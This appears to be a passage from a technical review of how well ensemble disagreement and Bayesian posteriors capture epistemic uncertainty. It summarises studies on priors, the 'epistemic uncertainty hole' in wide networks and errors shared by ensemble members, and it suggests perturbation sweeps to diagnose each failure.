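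D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe the two extremes. In one, a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. A little data identifies the right one, and the uncertainty disappears everywhere. In the other, a Gaussian process has a kernel that depends only on distance,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big).$$

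A noise-free observation at a distance of $3l$ lowers the variance at $x$ by only about 0.01%, so uncertainty stays high far from the data. Very wide ReLU networks also correspond to Gaussian processes, but their kernels do not behave like a measure of distance. D'Angelo and Henning therefore see no principled reason to expect these networks' uncertainty to indicate which inputs are unfamiliar.

Real networks also have weights about which the training data give no information. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are always black. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero in training, so their posterior equals their prior. When noise brightens the corners, a Bayesian network multiplies it by weights drawn at random from the prior,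 which lowers accuracy even though the uncertainty has not collapsed. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a Bayesian ResNet-20 scored 44% and an ordinarily trained one 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. Ordinary training with regularisation pushes the unused weights towards zero, so an ensemble of such networks would mostly ignore the corners and would not disagree about them.

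Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, separates the true epistemic uncertainty from the ensemble's estimate of it. In this example, all training inputs come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label matches a hidden coin 90% of the time. Data from region 0 carry no information about the hidden coin, so the epistemic uncertainty about a label in region 1 stays at

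$$\log 2 - h(0.1) \approx 0.368,$$

where $h(0.1)$ is the entropy of a 90/10 prediction. No quantity of data from region 0 lowers it, while a few labels from region 1 would remove most of it. This contradicts the claim that epistemic uncertainty itself must vanish as familiar data accumulate.

Young trained an ensemble of eight small networks on this problem, and their disagreement almost disappeared, with mutual information falling from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks agreed because each had learned the best available answer for region 1, which is 50/50. That answer has maximum entropy, so a score based on total uncertainty would still flag region 1, even though a score based on disagreement would not.

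This collapse occurs when training determines the answer in region 1, as it can for networks trained across many simulated problems. An ensemble trained once on a single dataset is closer to Young's other case, a linear model with more weights than examples. There the variance among members at an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $Px$ is the part of $x$ in directions that no training input covers. If the true weights have a prior standard deviation of $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$. With $\alpha$ at a third of $\tau$, the ensemble reports a ninth of the right value. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. That is too harsh for a monitor that only ranks inputs, because the error is the same factor everywhere and leaves the order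 intact.

A posterior does not always shrink with more data. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many different weights can represent the same function, so data may not determine the weights. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), the posterior over the weights widened from 0.05 to 0.11 as the share of training data rose from 1% to 20%, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) finds that even the predictions do not become more certain if the number of parameters and the input dimension grow in proportion to the data. The argument by Li and colleagues therefore holds for their last-layer model and other models that familiar data constrain at every input, but not for Bayesian models in general.

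One remedy is to choose a prior over functions that keeps uncertainty high away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning note that methods for imposing such priors on networks require the user to specify the inputs where the prior should apply, which is difficult when nobody knows what unfamiliar inputs will look like. A prior that improves predictions can also lower uncertainty far from the data. On data with a repeating pattern, a Gaussian process with a kernel for repeating functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the distance-based kernel, but its uncertainty was also low far from the data. If the pattern continues, this low uncertainty is appropriate for a score meant to track errors, but not for one meant to detect novelty.

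Izmailov and colleagues propose the opposite kind of prior, which keeps weights small in directions the training data do not cover. This prior improved accuracy under shift, but it should also reduce the disagreement that would mark such inputs as unfamiliar. According to *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025), SNGP's approximation of the Gaussian process also makes uncertainty tend to zero with unlimited data, even far from the training inputs. The approximation uses a fixed number of features, so it behaves like the linear layer above.

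Researchers can detect this failure by training the same model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data and repeating the perturbation sweep each time. If adding data pushes epistemic uncertainty towards zero at every perturbation strength but barely reduces the error at high strengths, the uncertainty no longer signals the errors that remain.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that large networks trained on few examples can have very little epistemic uncertainty. In principle they should have the most, because many functions fit a small dataset and a larger network can represent more of them.

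They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, varying the layer width and the number of training images. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, both across ensembles of ten networks and across 30 runs of a single network with MC-Dropout. On MNIST, uncertainty fell as training data increased, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply for wide networks trained on few images, which is the "hole" of the title. Poor accuracy does not explain the drop, since wider networks were generally more accurate than narrow ones trained on the same images.

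An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks showed a similar pattern. Its uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then began to fall. With small training sets, its uncertainty was also about the same for right and wrong answers, so it didn't help identify errors even on familiar images.

The effect on novelty detection was worse. Wide CIFAR-10 networks trained on few images, and narrow ones trained on many, assigned lower average uncertainty to house numbers than to familiar test images. The AUROC for detecting the house numbers fell below 0.5 in both cases. On MNIST, average uncertainty stayed higher for the unfamiliar images, which were pictures of clothing, but the gap shrank as the ensemble's networks grew.

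*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network already acts like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Averages vary less than the individual values that go into them. Suppose the probabilities that individual networks assign to a class are centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a mutual information of roughly 0.08. If each member is instead the average of 16 such networks, the standard deviation drops to 0.05 and the mutual information to about 0.005, although the averaged prediction is the same.

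Kirsch confirmed the effect for explicit averages by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and measuring the disagreement between groups. Larger groups disagreed less, and their AUROC for detecting house numbers declined modestly. Mutual information also fell in wider MNIST networks, but the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly. Uncertainty scores can therefore be low and still rank inputs well, though a threshold chosen for a small network would not work for a larger one.

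A theorem supports part of this explanation. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study regression models that train only the last layer and have more random features than training examples. They prove that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures how much extra width would change the prediction. This variance shrinks as the members widen, even with no additional data. Neither account explains why narrow networks trained on plentiful data gave lower uncertainty for house numbers than for familiar images.

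To remedy this, Kirsch tried to recover the hidden ensemble. Selecting ten different subsets of weights from one wide MNIST network restored most of the mutual information of a real ensemble, but the entropy of the extracted ensemble's prediction was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy. In large ImageNet classifiers, Kirsch removed the step that averages over parts of the image and treated the parts as separate ensemble members. For the ResNets, rejecting images on which the parts disagreed gave better accuracy than using the original network's entropy, but worse calibration. Much of the advantage disappeared after rescaling the confidence.

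In a sweep, the hole would show up as disagreement that falls as the perturbation gets stronger, or as an AUROC below 0.5 for separating perturbed inputs from clean ones. Repeating the sweep at several network widths would show whether network size is responsible. The average disagreement and its AUROC need separate plots, since in the MNIST test one fell while the other rose.

### Mistakes that ensemble members share

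Ensemble members that make the same mistake do not disagree about it, as with the straight lines fitted to a curve. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns of this in networks used in place of engineering simulations.

Ensemble members usually share their training data and architecture, and they may also share part of their training path. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different halves of a dataset. Some pairs ended in the same basin, meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights. Networks in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks in different basins, so different training data alone did not guarantee different errors. Large batches and small learning rates made pairs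 more likely to end in the same basin.

Separately developed models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so the 87% is clearer evidence of shared errors. The questions were not deliberately shifted, so shared misconceptions can make an ensemble wrong on familiar material as well.

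*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement between world models tracks their prediction error at different distances from the training data. World models predict what will follow from an agent's actions. With five models trained from different random seeds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. The correlation also weakened as the starting situations and actions moved further from the training data, where a user would most want a warning.

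One remedy is a more diverse ensemble. Hepburn and colleagues recommend separate random seeds when diversity matters more than saving training compute. But diversity can make the individual members worse. Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which bagging, which trains each member on a different resample of the data, harmed ensembles of neural networks. Another remedy is to add information that does not depend on disagreement. In the world-model test, an equal-weight combination of disagreement and a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. DEUP also uses novelty as evidence about error.

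Hepburn and colleagues use "wrong agreement" for the share of inputs on which two ensemble members give the same wrong answer. Plotting it against perturbation strength is the most direct way to find shared mistakes. Suppose that at some strength two networks are each wrong on 30% of images, and they give the same wrong answer on 27%. The networks then agree on the label in nine out of ten of each one's errors. If wrong agreement rises almost as fast as the error rate as the perturbation gets stronger, adding more members of the same kind will not help. Researchers can then replace one member with a network that has a different architecture or training data, and check whether the curve falls.
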